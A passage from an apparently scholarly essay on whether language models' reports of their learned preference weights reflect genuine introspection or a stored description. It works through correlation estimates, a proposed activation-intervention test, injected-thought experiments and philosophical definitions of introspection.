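Let $R$ stand for the reported weights, $L$ for the learned weights and $T$ for the target weights. Suppose the reports follow only the targets, so that for anyone who knows the targets, the learned weights are no further help in predicting the reports. If the relationships are also linear, then

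$$r_{RL} = r_{RT}\, r_{TL} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_{RT} = \frac{.54}{.84} \approx .64$$

GPT-4o's reports would then match the rule in its training data better than they match its own choices. For GPT-4o-mini, the predicted correlation between reports and targets is .50/.87, or .57. If the reports instead follow only the learned weights, and the experimenters measured those weights perfectly, GPT-4o's reports should correlate with the targets at .54 × .84, or .45.

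These are predictions and not results. Plunkett and colleagues compare the reports with the learned weights in their main analysis, but they have published their data, so the missing correlation should be easy to calculate. The deciding number would be the partial correlation between reports and learned weights with the targets removed:

$$r_{RL \cdot T} = \frac{r_{RL} - r_{RT}\, r_{TL}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{RT}^2)(1 - r_{TL}^2)}}$$

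It is zero if the reports follow only the targets. If the reports follow the learned weights, it depends on how reliably the experimenters measured those weights, as this table shows for GPT-4o.

| Reliability of the learned weights | Correlation of reports with targets | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | .45 | .33 |
| .90 | .50 | .25 |
| .80 | .57 | .14 |
| .71 | .64 | 0 |

In the last row, all the apparent departures from the targets are measurement noise. The model has learned the targets exactly, so describing itself is the same as describing the rule. A partial correlation near zero would therefore be evidence against self-knowledge only if the researchers had measured the learned weights well, which would take more than fifty choices per character. With 500 independent attributes, the margin of error would be about .09 either way, small enough to distinguish the correlations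 in the first two rows from zero.

Common sense could also produce a positive result, and the untrained model's answers give a rough limit on its effect. They correlate with GPT-4o's departures from the targets at about .10/√(1 − .84²), or .18. Reports based only on the targets and this kind of common sense could not produce a partial correlation above .18, so a clearly higher one would be evidence of some self-knowledge.

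Researchers should run this test on reports made before the practice in reporting, because that practice used the target weights as the right answers. Even a clear positive result would not rule out cached self-knowledge, because the training that made GPT-4o's choices depart from the targets could also have stored a description with the same departures.

### Changing the choices alone

To find out whether the choice process causes the report, researchers need to change only that process, as in the experiment suggested earlier for the risk vector. Suppose a model reports −70 for Macbeth's ceiling height and chooses accordingly. The researchers find where in the network a difference in ceiling height makes the model favour one flat, and they reverse that effect while the model runs. The model now picks high ceilings for Macbeth. Keeping the reversal in place, they ask for his weights in a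 fresh context. A model that recites a stored description will still report −70. If the report moves towards +70, it depends on the choice process, either because the model reads that process or because it simulates choices.

The intervention could mislead in two ways. It might affect the words of the report directly, for example by making the model favour high ceilings in everything it writes. The researchers should therefore check that the model's reports about other characters and its answers to general questions about ceilings stay the same. The intervention might also act at too late a layer. Swapping the letters A and B at the last layer would reverse every choice without changing the comparison of the flats, so a model that bases its report on that comparison would still report −70. Trying the intervention at several layers would help identify this problem.

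Binder and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close. They trained a GPT-4o model to predict its own behaviour, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which behaves differently. These examples contained no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On new prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

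The change was clearest when the model predicted which of two options it would choose on ethical grounds, such as the more wealth-seeking one. Its predictions matched the new behaviour in 76.0% of these cases and the old in 24.0%. So the model's description of itself was not simply left over from its earlier training in self-prediction. But fine-tuning can change a stored description along with the behaviour, and a causal test has to avoid this problem. Binder and colleagues think another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way, but comparing the two models directly would provide better evidence.

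### Injected thoughts and other recent tests

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* identifies one kind of experiment that, as far as its authors know, does rule out a stored description. Researchers add a steering vector for a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. They add the vector only while the model runs, so training can't have stored a description of it. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept.

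Singh and colleagues doubt that this shows access to internal states. They added a condition that left the model's activations alone but included a prompt telling it that it was obsessed with the concept. When Llama 3.1 70B could answer only "injected thought" or "no intervention", it often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When it could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, it performed near chance. It may have detected something odd but been unable to distinguish a change in its activations from a change in the prompt.

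A model may also say "yes" more often just because the vector disrupts its output. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by checking whether injection also makes models more likely to say "yes" to unrelated factual questions, and it concludes that current open models don't meet its conditions for introspection. *Counterfactual Self-Reports Are Not Well-Posed* (2026) found that changing the examples in the prompt changed what three open models reported, even when the intervention stayed the same.

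Singh and colleagues also examined experiments in which the model predicts labels calculated from its own activations. The model sees labeled sentences and then labels new ones. A simple classifier that used only the input, before any layer had processed it, did about as well as the model. When the researchers made the labels meaningless by shuffling the data behind them, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

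They conclude from this that in any test of introspection, the input alone should contain little information about the right answer, while the model's internal states should contain a lot. The Macbeth experiment meets this condition reasonably well, because the untrained model receives the same prompt and can hardly predict the weights. An experiment on injected thoughts rules out cached self-knowledge, but it tests whether a model notices an artificial disturbance. The causal test for Macbeth would combine random preferences with an intervention during the run, and it would concern the preferences an auditor wants to know about.

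### How little counts as introspection

Whether a successful result counts as introspection depends on the definition. Some philosophers want a minimal definition that could apply to people, animals and machines. As Zakharova reports, Kammerer and Frankish require only that a system represent its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Comsa and Shanahan propose that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the state and the report. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* questions which causal processes should qualify.

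In cached self-knowledge, training causes both the model's choices and its stored description of them, so the two are causally connected, but the process that makes the choices doesn't produce the report. A definition of introspection that accepts any causal connection would count the description as introspection. A sensible minimal definition should require that the report would change if the state it describes changed, because that is also what makes a report useful to an auditor.

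*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, a model's reports must be more reliable than any process a third party could use that takes no more computation. GPT-4o would probably have failed this standard before its practice in reporting. An observer who saw ten of its choices for a character could estimate the weights just as a model silently simulating choices would. The correlation would be about .77 if GPT-4o chose consistently. Noise in the learned weights might reduce the measured correlation to .65, which is still higher than the .54 from ten reports. The choices also take less computation, because each is a single letter and a report is five numbers.

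Zakharova objects that minimal definitions of introspection leave out the subject, the one whose mental states are being reported. She argues that this subject must persist over time, and that language models lack the necessary psychological continuity. She also argues that people who introspect can't be mistaken about whose state they are describing. If you feel pain, you can't be wrong about whether it is yours. GPT-4o's reports lack this guarantee if they rest on a description of the training data, because the same description would fit GPT-4o-mini, which learned from the same demonstrations.

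She also objects that many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting, which is a fair criticism of definitions that require only self-monitoring. The demand for a persisting subject is less relevant to an audit. A bank that wants to know whether its loan model favours Canadians needs an answer that depends on how the model decides, whether or not the model is such a subject.

Singh and colleagues accept that there are weaker notions of introspection, but in the strong sense they require one process to monitor another in the same system. Privileged access is necessary for this but not sufficient. A model also reads its internal states when it classifies a film review as positive or negative, and nobody calls that introspection. A model that passed the causal test might read Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings in the same way. To show introspection in the strong sense, researchers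 would need to find a separate mechanism that monitors the choice, for example one that can fail while the choices remain correct.
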